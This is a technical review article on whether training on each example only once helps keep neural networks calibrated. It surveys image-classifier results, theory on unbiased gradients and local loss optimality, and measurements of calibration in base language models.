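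| MLP-Mixer, in a test of dataset size | – | – | 7 |

The BiT and ViT models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet for 20,000 steps, with 512 images per step. That is about 10 million images, or eight passes over the training set.

The two best-calibrated families made far fewer passes over JFT-300M than BiT did, as we would expect if repetition harms calibration. But this pattern is equally consistent with an effect of architecture or training algorithm, since those also differed.

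Minderer and colleagues came closer to testing repetition. They pretrained BiT models on different numbers of images for a fixed number of steps, so using fewer images meant repeating each one more often. The number of images had little consistent effect on ECE, which is evidence against a large, lasting effect of repetition in pretraining.

Minderer and colleagues measured calibration only after fine-tuning, which limits this evidence. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the fine-tuning method for BiT, which replaces the final layer with one whose weights start at zero. This removes any excess scale in the old final layer, and every model then makes the same repeated passes over ImageNet. Fine-tuning could therefore remove harm to calibration caused by repetition in pretraining, and could also add harm of its own.

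Longer pretraining on a fixed number of images raised ECE slightly. For the 101-layer BiT, the longer schedule reduced the error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. The longer schedule had more steps and repeated the images more often. Repetition made little difference when the number of steps was fixed, so the extra steps may have mattered more.

One experiment came close to a single pass. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, kept the amount of computation fixed and pretrained models on 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of JFT-300M, which meant 233, 70, 23 and 7 passes over the data. They then trained for the same number of steps on about 3 billion images, or roughly 0.7 of a pass. They measured accuracy but not calibration. Minderer and colleagues included an MLP-Mixer pretrained on 2.5 billion images, but it too had been fine-tuned on ImageNet before they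 tested it.

CLIP avoids that last stage, since it can classify ImageNet images without training on them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains that CLIP made 32 passes over its image–caption pairs, with random cropping as the only augmentation. It was still well calibrated for its accuracy, so repetition over a large dataset does not always produce overconfidence. But CLIP's training task also differs from ordinary classification. It has to pick out each image's caption from the 32,768 in a batch, so an image that returns in a later epoch comes with different wrong answers.

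Regularization complicates the comparison further, because researchers used more of it where data repeated most. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, on ImageNet and ImageNet-21k but not on JFT-300M. Tolstikhin and colleagues likewise added MixUp and other measures only on the two smaller datasets. *Mixing and Shifting* (2022) combined 300 epochs on ImageNet with MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, random erasing and several other measures. Such training uses each photograph 300 times, but rarely in the same form or with the same target.

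These models show that a large network need not be overconfident, even after many passes over its data. They can't be used to measure how much a single pass would help, because that would require comparing networks with the same architecture, regularization and number of training steps that differ only in whether their examples repeat.

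## Why might training on each example only once protect calibration?

In theory, fresh and repeated examples should affect calibration differently, whatever the network's design. When every example is new, training steps on average reduce the loss on unseen data, which is lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities. When examples repeat, training reduces the loss on one particular sample, and the network can do that by assigning probabilities near 1 to labels it has already trained on. Aitchison (2024) makes this argument about language models in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*.

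### What a finite training set rewards

Suppose a training set has *N* examples, each with an input *x* and a label *y*, and let Q_w(y|x) be the probability that a network with weights *w* gives to label *y* for input *x*. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{train}}(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log Q_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This is the average log loss over the training examples. If all the inputs are different and the network is flexible enough, this loss is lowest when the network is certain of every training label, even where the outcome was partly due to chance.

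Suppose token A follows a certain context 70% of the time and token B follows it the other 30%. The training set contains this context once, followed by A.

| Probability given to A | Loss on the training example | Expected loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

A model that memorizes the example has almost no training loss, but its loss on new text more than doubles. Nearly all of that loss comes from the cases where B follows, each of which has a loss of 4.6.

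If the context instead appeared in ten separate sentences, seven continuing with A and three with B, the training loss would be lowest when the model gave A a probability of 0.7. With ten copies of a single sentence, the loss would still be lowest when the model was certain of the continuation. Aitchison's derivation assumes that each input occurs only once, which is not true of common phrases. The variety of their continuations may itself help calibration.

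### Why a fresh example gives an unbiased gradient

The loss on new data is an average over *P*, the process that generates the data:

$$L(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\log Q_w(y \mid x)\right]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because *P* is unknown. But a batch of *B* new examples gives an estimate of it:

$$\hat{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log Q_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The estimate is too high for some batches and too low for others, but it is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible batches is exactly *L(w)*. Likewise, the estimate's gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight, averages to the gradient of *L(w)*. Ordinary single-pass training is therefore already gradient descent on the loss for new data, with random noise in each step.

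The estimate has to be unbiased for the weights the network has at that moment. If *w_t* is the set of weights just before step *t*, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{L}(w_t) \mid w_t\right] = L(w_t)$$

This holds if the batch is independent of *w_t*. In a single pass, *w_t* depends only on earlier batches, so the next batch is independent of it. In a second epoch, the weights already depend on the examples in the batch, so the condition fails.

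In the 70% example, let *p* be the model's probability for A. The gradient of the loss with respect to A's logit is *p* − 1 when A follows and *p* when B follows, so its average over fresh examples is *p* − 0.7. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the gradient. At *p* = 0.99, the average gradient is +0.29, so fresh examples lower the probability towards 0.7, where the average gradient is zero. But if training keeps repeating a single example in which A followed, the gradient is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the probability rises further.

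*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) had already made this argument informally. In one epoch over a large dataset, drawing training examples is practically the same as drawing new ones from the underlying source. The average training loss over the last few batches is therefore close to the test loss, and developers hardly need a separate validation set. Training loss can't replace test loss in this way once data repeat. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) relied on held-out loss instead, because models trained for more passes over fewer tokens had better training loss but worse held-out loss.

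Aitchison also sees no reason to expect Bayesian methods, which average the predictions of many plausible sets of weights, to improve calibration or reduce overfitting in language-model pretraining. Such averaging can reduce the overconfidence that comes from fitting a small dataset, but it does so by minimizing the expected loss on new data, which single-pass training already optimizes directly.

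Evidence from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues supports the part about calibration. Recalibrating 45 public language model checkpoints reduced held-out log loss by less than 0.34%. But combining the predictions of separately trained models gave a lower loss than the models had on average. Averaging predictions can therefore help even when there is little miscalibration to correct, because different models miss different information in the same context.

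### Where the argument stops

An unbiased gradient sets the average direction of training, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the true probabilities. Aitchison claims only that training with small enough steps will reach a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change would improve, though a very different set might still be better. A network that starts overfitted and trains only briefly on fresh data may also remain overfitted. The argument implies only that single-pass training won't, on average, make the overfitting worse.

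A more serious gap is that even a model that reaches the lowest loss it can on new data can be miscalibrated if no setting of its weights produces the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

Their example has one input, *x*, and two equally common classes. In class 0, *x* is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. An example with *x* below −1 is therefore always in class 0, and one with *x* above 1 is always in class 1. In the overlap between −1 and 1, the two classes are equally likely. The true probability of class 1 jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to 1, but logistic regression can only produce a smooth curve:

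$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

The expected log loss is lowest when *b* = 0 and *a* is about 1.45. At *x* = 0.5, this model gives class 1 a probability of 0.67, although the true probability is 0.5. At *x* = 2, it gives 0.95, although class 1 is certain. All its probabilities between 0.19 and 0.81 come from inputs in the overlap, so class 1 is correct only half the time when the model gives it a 75% chance. When the model gives it a 90% chance, class 1 is always correct.

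| Predictor | ECE with very fine bins | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Best logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Same model with corrected outputs | 0 | 0.35 |

The correction in the last row replaces every probability between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, and all others with 0 or 1. Logistic regression would not learn this correction from more data, because the model already has the lowest loss on new data that its form allows. Temperature scaling would not help either, because it only changes the slope *a*, which is already at its best value.

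### Local loss optimality

The correction in that example depends only on the model's output, not on the input *x*. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its expected loss. For example, if events that a model gives an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time, changing 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the expected log loss on those predictions from 0.78 to 0.67.

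In practice models are at best nearly calibrated, and a network cannot easily compute a correction that jumps about wildly. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only smooth corrections. These replace a probability *v* with *v* + η(*v*), where the adjustment η never changes by more than *v* does, so that similar predictions receive similar adjustments. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in loss that such a correction can achieve. For squared loss, it is

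$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x))^2\right] - \min_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(y-f(x)-\eta(f(x))\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, *f(x)* is the model's probability, and the corrected value must stay between 0 and 1. A model is locally loss-optimal if this gap is zero. Its loss may still be far above the lowest possible, as with a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

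They measure calibration with the smooth calibration error, which is the strongest link between the model's errors and any smooth function of its probabilities:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \max_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\right]$$

In this definition, η must also lie between −1 and 1. Unlike ECE, this measure needs no bins, so it doesn't jump when a prediction crosses a boundary. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the two quantities bound each other:

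$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

If either the smooth calibration error or the gap is close to zero, so is the other. A model that always assigns a probability of 0.99 to an event with a frequency of 0.7 has a smooth calibration error of 0.29 and a gap of 0.29², or about 0.08.

For log loss, the corrections apply to the logits instead, because a small change to a probability near 0 or 1 can change the log loss greatly. The smooth calibration error is then at most the square root of half the gap, so even a gap of 0.01 allows a calibration error of up to 0.07.

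These proofs cover predictions with two possible outcomes. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the equivalence to language models. For example, a correction might reduce the probability of the top answer whenever the model gives it 70%. They assume that pretraining has already taught the model any correction it could easily learn from a little fine-tuning. They consider this plausible for the model's confidence in its top answer, but not for its whole distribution over many answers, which would require too many different corrections.

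Błasiok and colleagues suggest why deep networks might be close to local loss optimality. A few extra layers can compute a smooth function of one number, such as a correction to the network's output. If such a correction would noticeably reduce the network's test loss, its developers could get the same benefit by adding layers and retraining, and developers of the best models have probably already taken such easy gains. Gradient descent may also find the correction by itself by adjusting the network's existing layers, which isn't possible in logistic regression because it has no extra layers to adjust.

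Błasiok and colleagues also prove a result for an idealized kind of training that minimizes squared loss on new data plus λ times the model's complexity. If the model can make any smooth correction by adding at most one unit of complexity, the post-processing gap is at most λ and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Some researchers think gradient descent on neural networks works roughly like this, but nobody has established it. Błasiok and colleagues describe the connection between their theorems and real networks as heuristic.

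A model is calibrated on new data only if it is locally loss-optimal on that data. Błasiok and colleagues expect both older and newer networks to be close to optimal on their training loss, because training reduces it. The older image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. For example, temperature scaling lowered the held-out loss of Guo and colleagues' ResNet, so the network was not locally optimal on new images. With a massive dataset, reducing the training loss is practically the same as reducing the loss on new data, so a network that is locally optimal on its training data should be close to optimal on new data.

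The two theories therefore complement each other, with each covering one of the two terms in Carrell and colleagues' bound on held-out ECE. A flexible network can keep ECE low on its training data, and fresh data can keep the calibration generalization gap small.

However, local loss optimality does not require a single pass, because it depends on the final model and not on how often the examples were repeated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between language models and image classifiers to what their developers monitor. Developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate improves. If this is right, stopping early could protect calibration even when data repeat. But the protection might be incomplete. Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error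 can reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the model with the lowest held-out loss of its training run may still benefit from a simple correction.

### Do a few repeats break the argument or only weaken it?

Strictly speaking, the unbiased-gradient argument fails as soon as an example repeats, but the harm depends on how far each repeat moves the model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives A a probability of 0.7, then trains repeatedly on one example in which A followed. Each repeat increases A's logit by 0.1 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's current probability for A.

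| Repeats | Probability given to A | Loss on the example | Expected loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Four repeats do almost no harm, because the expected loss is nearly flat around the true probability. The calculation leaves out the rest of the training data, which would tend to pull the probability back towards 0.7. But if each step were 100 times as large, a single repeat would raise the probability to 0.98. A few repeats are therefore harmless only if the network retains little from each one.

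In the worst case, one extra pass is enough to ruin a model. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied convex losses, which have no separate local minima to get stuck in. With *n* examples and a step size η of about 1/√*n*, the loss after a single pass exceeds the best possible loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess, up to a constant factor, is

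$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt{T}$$

where *T* is the total number of steps. After two passes *T* is 2*n*, so the second term is about 1.4 however large the dataset is. In their construction, the model has hundreds of times as many parameters as examples, so its weights can record the whole training set during the first pass. The second pass then moves the model towards a solution that fits only those examples. The loss also has sharp corners, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open what happens with smooth losses.

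Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, found much milder effects in linear regression with far more examples than parameters. When *K* is much smaller than the logarithm of the dataset's size, a single pass would need a dataset about *K* times larger to match the test loss of *K* epochs, so each repeat is worth nearly as much as a pass over fresh data. With more epochs, this multiple levels off at a value that grows with the logarithm of the original dataset's size, so larger datasets can be repeated more times. This result assumes the best constant learning rate for each run. They saw the same broad pattern when they pretrained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens.

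Other results suggest that language models are closer to the mild case than to the worst one. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports on models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, test loss was lowest after four or six epochs and was still lower after twelve than after one. On computer code, it was lowest after about three epochs, and twelve were clearly worse than one. The single-epoch models trained for fewer steps, so these results show that a few repeats are better than stopping after one pass, but they don't show that repeats are as good as fresh data.

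*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) found that training image classifiers on fresh or repeated images gave similar test results until the network made almost no mistakes on its training images. This is consistent with logits starting to grow without limit once a network classifies all its training images correctly.

But these studies measured loss or error rather than calibration. A few repeats that leave the loss almost unchanged could still make a model overconfident, so a proper test has to measure calibration on both fresh and repeated data.

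## What happens when fresh and repeated data are compared directly?

In a small experiment, Carrell and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images 100 times became badly overconfident, while networks trained for just as long on new images stayed close to calibrated. This is direct evidence that repeating data can harm calibration, though the harm did not begin with the first repeats.

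### Training on the same images or on new ones

The comparison needs far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Carrell and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a set of six million artificial images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy labelled them. The main experiments used only two of the ten classes, cars and trucks.

In the main comparison, each network processed either 10,000 images 100 times each or one million different images once. Carrell and colleagues used little or no weight decay. They also used no augmentation, so that the networks trained on repeated data could easily fit their 10,000 images. They studied a small vision transformer in detail and also trained ResNets, DenseNets, MLP-Mixers and other designs.

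The vision transformer went through three stages on repeated data.

| Point in training | Test error | Test ECE | Confidence on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 608 | High | Low | In line with accuracy |
| Batch 992 | Still falling | Rising | Mostly 0.9 or higher |
| Batch 4,032 | Settled | Close to the test error | Mostly in the top bin |

Early in training, test ECE was below 0.05 even though test error was above 20%. Training error and training ECE both fell towards zero by the end. On fresh data, training ECE and test ECE both approached zero. The test ECEs of the two runs stayed close to each other until about batch 500, when the repeated-data network's began to rise.

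Two patterns held in nearly all these experiments. Training ECE was close to zero throughout training, even while the network still made many training mistakes. The calibration generalization gap was also no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, for every architecture and at every stage. Together with the earlier bound on held-out ECE, these patterns give

$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \underbrace{\text{training ECE}}_{\approx\, 0} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}| \;\lesssim\; |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|$$

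A network with a training error of 1% and a test error of 8% should therefore have a test ECE of at most about 7%. Similar patterns appeared with all ten classes and 25,000 training images.

A fresh-data network had a test ECE of 0.05 or less over a wide range of test errors during its training. This suggests that high accuracy was not the only reason the fresh-data networks were well calibrated, although a network that is rarely wrong cannot be very overconfident. In contrast, eight networks that trained for 100 epochs on between 500 and 10,000 images had a final ECE that rose roughly in proportion to their test error. The networks with fewer images also trained for fewer steps, so this result does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

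### Why ECE approaches the test error

If a network is certain of every answer, all its predictions fall in one bin with a confidence of 1. The ECE is then the difference between 1 and the accuracy, which is the error rate:

$$\text{ECE} = |\text{accuracy} - 1| = \text{error}$$

A network that assigns 100% confidence to every prediction and misclassifies 8% of new images has a test ECE of 8%. On its training images, where it makes no mistakes, its ECE is zero. The calibration gap and the error gap are both 8 percentage points, so the bound holds with equality in this limiting case.

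The near-zero training ECE at the end of training is therefore no surprise. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* proves a more precise version. Let *mᵢ* be the margin on training image *i*, which with more than two classes is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the others. If a network with *K* classes classifies all *n* training images correctly, then

$$\frac{Q}{K} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} \;\le\; (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}$$

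With two classes and a margin of at least 5 on every image, the training ECE is below 0.7%. Larger logits reduce it further but make the network more overconfident on test images.

### When the error gap limits the calibration gap

Carrell and colleagues present their bound as an observation and say that it is not universally true. A short calculation shows when to expect it. Suppose a network is calibrated on its training images and overconfident in every bin on test images. Its test ECE is then its average test confidence minus its test accuracy. If it is also no more confident on test images than on training images,

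$$\text{test ECE} = \text{conf}_{\text{test}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \text{conf}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}} = \text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}$$

The last expression is the error gap. These conditions are plausible for a network that overfits. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet is consistent with the bound on CIFAR-100. It had an ECE of 16.5% and a test error of 27.8%. The test error is roughly the error gap if the network made almost no training mistakes.

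The bound does not follow from the definitions, and it can fail if the conditions don't hold. As a contrived example, suppose a network gives half its answers a confidence of 0.6 and the other half a confidence of 1. On the training images, 60% of the first half and all of the second half are right. On the test images, the two accuracies are swapped. Accuracy is 80% on both sets, so the error gap is zero, but the ECE is 0 on the training images and 0.4 on the test images.

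Real networks also depart from the two patterns. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* tracked a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and found that, with log loss, training ECE started low, rose in the middle of training and then fell. With squared loss, it rose and stayed high. Carrell and colleagues limited their claim to log loss, so only the log-loss result counts against it.

Fitting the training images too closely raises a network's confidence, so it cannot explain the calibration error of underconfident networks such as the ConvNeXt model that Hekler and colleagues tested.

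A proved limit on the calibration gap does exist for two classes, but it does not involve the error gap. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, showed that

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{8\,(I + B\log 2)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *B* is the number of bins, and *I* measures how much one could learn from the calibration gap about which examples the network had trained on. More distinct examples tighten the limit, and memorization can loosen it by increasing *I*. But the limit is loose in practice. With 4,000 examples and 15 bins, it is 0.14 even if *I* is zero.

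### How long do repeated images work as well as new ones?

The Deep Bootstrap study, which created CIFAR-5m, examined the same question for test performance in general. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs on 50,000 images, and identical networks for the same number of steps on five million images, each used once. They compared each pair until the repeated-data network's training error fell to 1%.

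The main measure was soft-error, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Training on fresh data and training on repeated data gave similar test soft-error for ResNets, fully connected networks and vision transformers. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, the difference was often within three percentage points. With a larger fixed dataset, the repeated-data network took longer to fit its images and stayed close to the fresh-data network for longer. The number of useful passes therefore depends on how quickly a network fits its data.

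Models with similar soft-error can still differ in calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a ResNet's test log loss diverged drastically between training on fresh data and training on repeated data, although its soft-error stayed close. They attribute this to the weights growing on repeated data, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the correct label for a certain kind of image is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and nothing in the image shows which. A network trained on fresh data learns to give A a probability of 0.9. A network that has memorized its training labels gives A a probability of 0.9999 on a random 90% of new images and gives B that probability on the other 10%. It is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

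| Network | Error | Soft-error | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | 10% | 18% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Memorized labels | 18% | 18% | 0.18 | 1.66 |

The two networks have the same soft-error, even though one is perfectly calibrated and the other is severely overconfident. The Deep Bootstrap results are therefore weak evidence that repeating data leaves calibration intact, though they are good evidence that repeated data can be useful for a long time.

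Carrell and colleagues' curves are better evidence on calibration. If their batches held 128 images, as in the Deep Bootstrap experiments, the test ECEs of the two runs diverged during the seventh pass over the 10,000 images. The first few repeats may therefore do little harm. But calibration began to worsen while test error was still falling, so a developer who trains until the error rate stops improving will stop too late to avoid the damage to calibration.

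### Does theory support a harmless early period?

Mathematical models of simpler learners show a similar early period. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, studied kernel regression, a method whose training resembles that of very wide networks. They proved that during one stage, training on a fixed sample gives a test error similar to that from training on the full distribution, even though the training error on the fixed sample is already much smaller. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) gives a more general explanation, in which the error curves for all dataset sizes overlap at first and those for smaller datasets separate sooner. Both analyses concern squared error and do not cover calibration.

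Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, did study calibration. Their model has at least as many effective parameters as training examples, so it can fit every label even though the labels are partly random. Each step of training uses the whole dataset, which makes every step a full epoch. They measured calibration error strictly, as the average squared distance between the model's probability and the true one:

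$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(p_w(x) - \Pr(y=1 \mid x)\bigr)^2\right]$$

If training stops at the right step, this error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. If training continues forever, the error stays above a positive constant and the test log loss becomes infinite. A model can therefore train on the same data many times and still be well calibrated, provided that training stops in time. The proof uses the true weights to choose the stopping step. A developer does not know these weights and would have to check performance on held-out data instead.

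Fresh and repeated data don't always give similar results early in training either. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample, a linear regression with 1,000 inputs and only 20 training examples, in which fresh data gave much better results. They also found larger differences for image networks trained on small datasets or without augmentation. Carrell and colleagues' main experiments used small datasets and no augmentation, so the harm from 100 epochs may be smaller in a typical image-training run.

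### Is the cause repetition or too little data?

The fresh-data networks in Carrell and colleagues' experiment had 100 times as many distinct images, so a shortage of data might explain the result as well as repetition does. These explanations can't be separated when the number of training steps is fixed, because a smaller dataset has to repeat more often.

However, the early part of the repeated-data run helps to separate them. During its first pass, a repeated-data network sees only new images, just as a fresh-data network does. Its test ECE was low at this stage and stayed low for some time afterwards, so having only 10,000 images did not make the network overconfident until it had trained on them repeatedly. But stopping training then would leave the network inaccurate. A developer with only 10,000 images therefore has to choose between a calibrated network that makes many mistakes and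 a more accurate one that is overconfident, unless some other measure limits the overconfidence.

Such measures exist in theory. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, studied stable training, in which replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most δ. They proved that the average of any measure between 0 and 1 then differs by at most δ between training and test data, and that stability also keeps calibration similar on the two. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise, is stable in this sense. With a privacy parameter of ε and no other leakage allowed,

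$$\delta = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

This is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 but 0.46 for ε = 1, so the guarantee is strong only when privacy is very strict. Still, it shows that data can be reused without producing a large calibration gap.

Carrell and colleagues' data also differ from text. A classifier assigned the labels in CIFAR-5m, so each image has one fixed label, and a perfect network could be certain of every answer and still be calibrated. Many passages of text have several plausible continuations, so even a perfect language model should often be unsure. Memorizing one continuation could therefore harm calibration in a way that these experiments do not test.

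Larger comparisons of fresh and repeated text have so far measured log loss. In pretraining with a fixed number of tokens, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* found that up to four epochs raised the loss by less than 2% compared with fresh data, while sixteen raised it by 10% to 50%. In fine-tuning, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 distinct ones lowered validation log loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Both effects are in the same direction as the one Carrell and colleagues found, but log loss alone doesn't measure how much of the difference is miscalibration.

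## How well calibrated are base language models, and how often did they see their data?

There is strong evidence that base language models are calibrated, at least on next tokens and short answers. If single-pass training explains this, the models should have been trained on most of their text only once. Many developers publish too little to check this, and the best-documented models were trained on a good deal of text more than once.

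### Multiple-choice questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. The prompts labelled each possible answer with a letter, so the model could answer with a single token. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples.

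Calibration depended on the format of the question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and accuracy and calibration got worse. They also argue that the model must see the options before it answers, so that it doesn't split its probability for an answer between different wordings.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported a less favourable earlier result: the probabilities models such as T5 gave to candidate answers were not well calibrated. Calibration improved when the researchers phrased each answer in several ways, so wording may partly explain the result.

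In 2023, OpenAI published a similar test of GPT-4 on part of MMLU. It sorted the model's probabilities for options A, B, C and D into bins and compared each bin with how often those options were correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but the version trained further as an assistant was much less so.

OpenAI's diagram includes all four options, which can make a model look better calibrated than a diagram of its top answers alone would. Suppose a model gives its top answers an average probability of 0.85, but only 79% of them are correct. It gives the other three options an average of 0.05 each, and each is correct 7% of the time. The gap is six percentage points for the top answer and two for each of the others, so the average over all four options is three.

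Exam questions have another weakness as a test of calibration. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, points out that pretraining data often contain questions from the tests used to evaluate models. A model can be confident and right about a question because it has already seen it, which reveals little about its calibration on new questions.

### Ordinary text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reduced this problem by using web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They recorded about 90,000 next-token predictions from each model on 96 texts. For the Pythia and Qwen models, they calculated the ECE of the top token with 15 equal-width bins.

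| Family | Models | Parameters | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | 0.6% to 1.3% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 0.6 billion to 30 billion | 0.6% to 0.9% |

Even the highest of these values is only a tenth of the 16.5% that Guo and colleagues found for their ResNet on CIFAR-100.

They also tried to lower the log loss of 45 models, including two more families, DataDecide and Delphi, by correcting their probabilities. The simplest correction used two fitted numbers to adjust the probability of the top token, then rescaled the others to match. They fitted it on half the texts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The largest reduction in log loss was 0.044%, and one model's log loss rose slightly.

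This correction cannot fix errors among the lower-ranked tokens, so they also tried more flexible ones. One gave every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset, and another used a small neural network. None of the corrections reduced any model's log loss by as much as 0.34%.

A small reduction does not prove that the calibration error is small. Let *q* be the model's probabilities, *c(q)* the frequencies that actually follow when the model predicts *q*, and *a(q)* the corrected probabilities. Then

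$$L(q) - L(a(q)) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(c(q)\,\|\,q\bigr)}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(c(q)\,\|\,a(q)\bigr)}_{\text{error left after correction}}$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from forecasting one distribution when another is true. It is never negative, so the reduction in loss is a lower bound on the calibration error. The reduction doesn't give an upper bound, because a poor correction can reduce the loss by far less than the calibration error.

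For example, suppose a model always gives its top token a probability of 0.7 and a single alternative 0.3. The top token is right 80% of the time when it is "cat" and 60% of the time when it is "dog". If the two cases are equally common, the top token is right 70% of the time overall, so a correction based only on the top probability would change nothing. Correcting the probabilities separately for each word would reduce the log loss by about 4%.

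The more flexible corrections could detect this kind of error, but they are hard to fit when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. In an earlier attempt, a neural-network correction overfitted and increased the held-out loss of one Pythia model by more than 20%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also trained models that predict text one byte at a time, so that each prediction has only 256 possible outcomes. For these models, flexible corrections removed less than 1% of the estimated loss that a perfect predictor would avoid, and the benefit generally shrank as the models grew.

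Log loss is also not very sensitive to moderate miscalibration. If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.55 but is right only half the time, the error adds about 0.005 to the log loss, which is only 0.2% of the largest Pythia model's loss of about 2.3 per token. The low ECE values are therefore better evidence of good calibration than the small reductions in log loss, though they measure calibration only for the top token.

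### Whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether language models' calibration extends to answers that can be worded in many ways. They put each question to a model 50 times and grouped its answers by meaning. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the model's answer was "Paris" with a confidence of 70%.

More than 650 evaluations covered models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematics collections and two factual ones. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Models tuned with human preferences or other rewards were often overconfident.

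Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems. Their confidence in an answer was the share of 50 attempts that reached it, so an answer reached 30 times had a confidence of 60%. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts ended in other answers, which kept confidence too low.

Nakkiran and colleagues expected this result. Their theory predicts calibration only where a model could easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, which is harder when the answer depends on a long calculation. They tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict that distribution for school-level mathematics problems. Calibration error was lower where the add-ons' predictions were more accurate.

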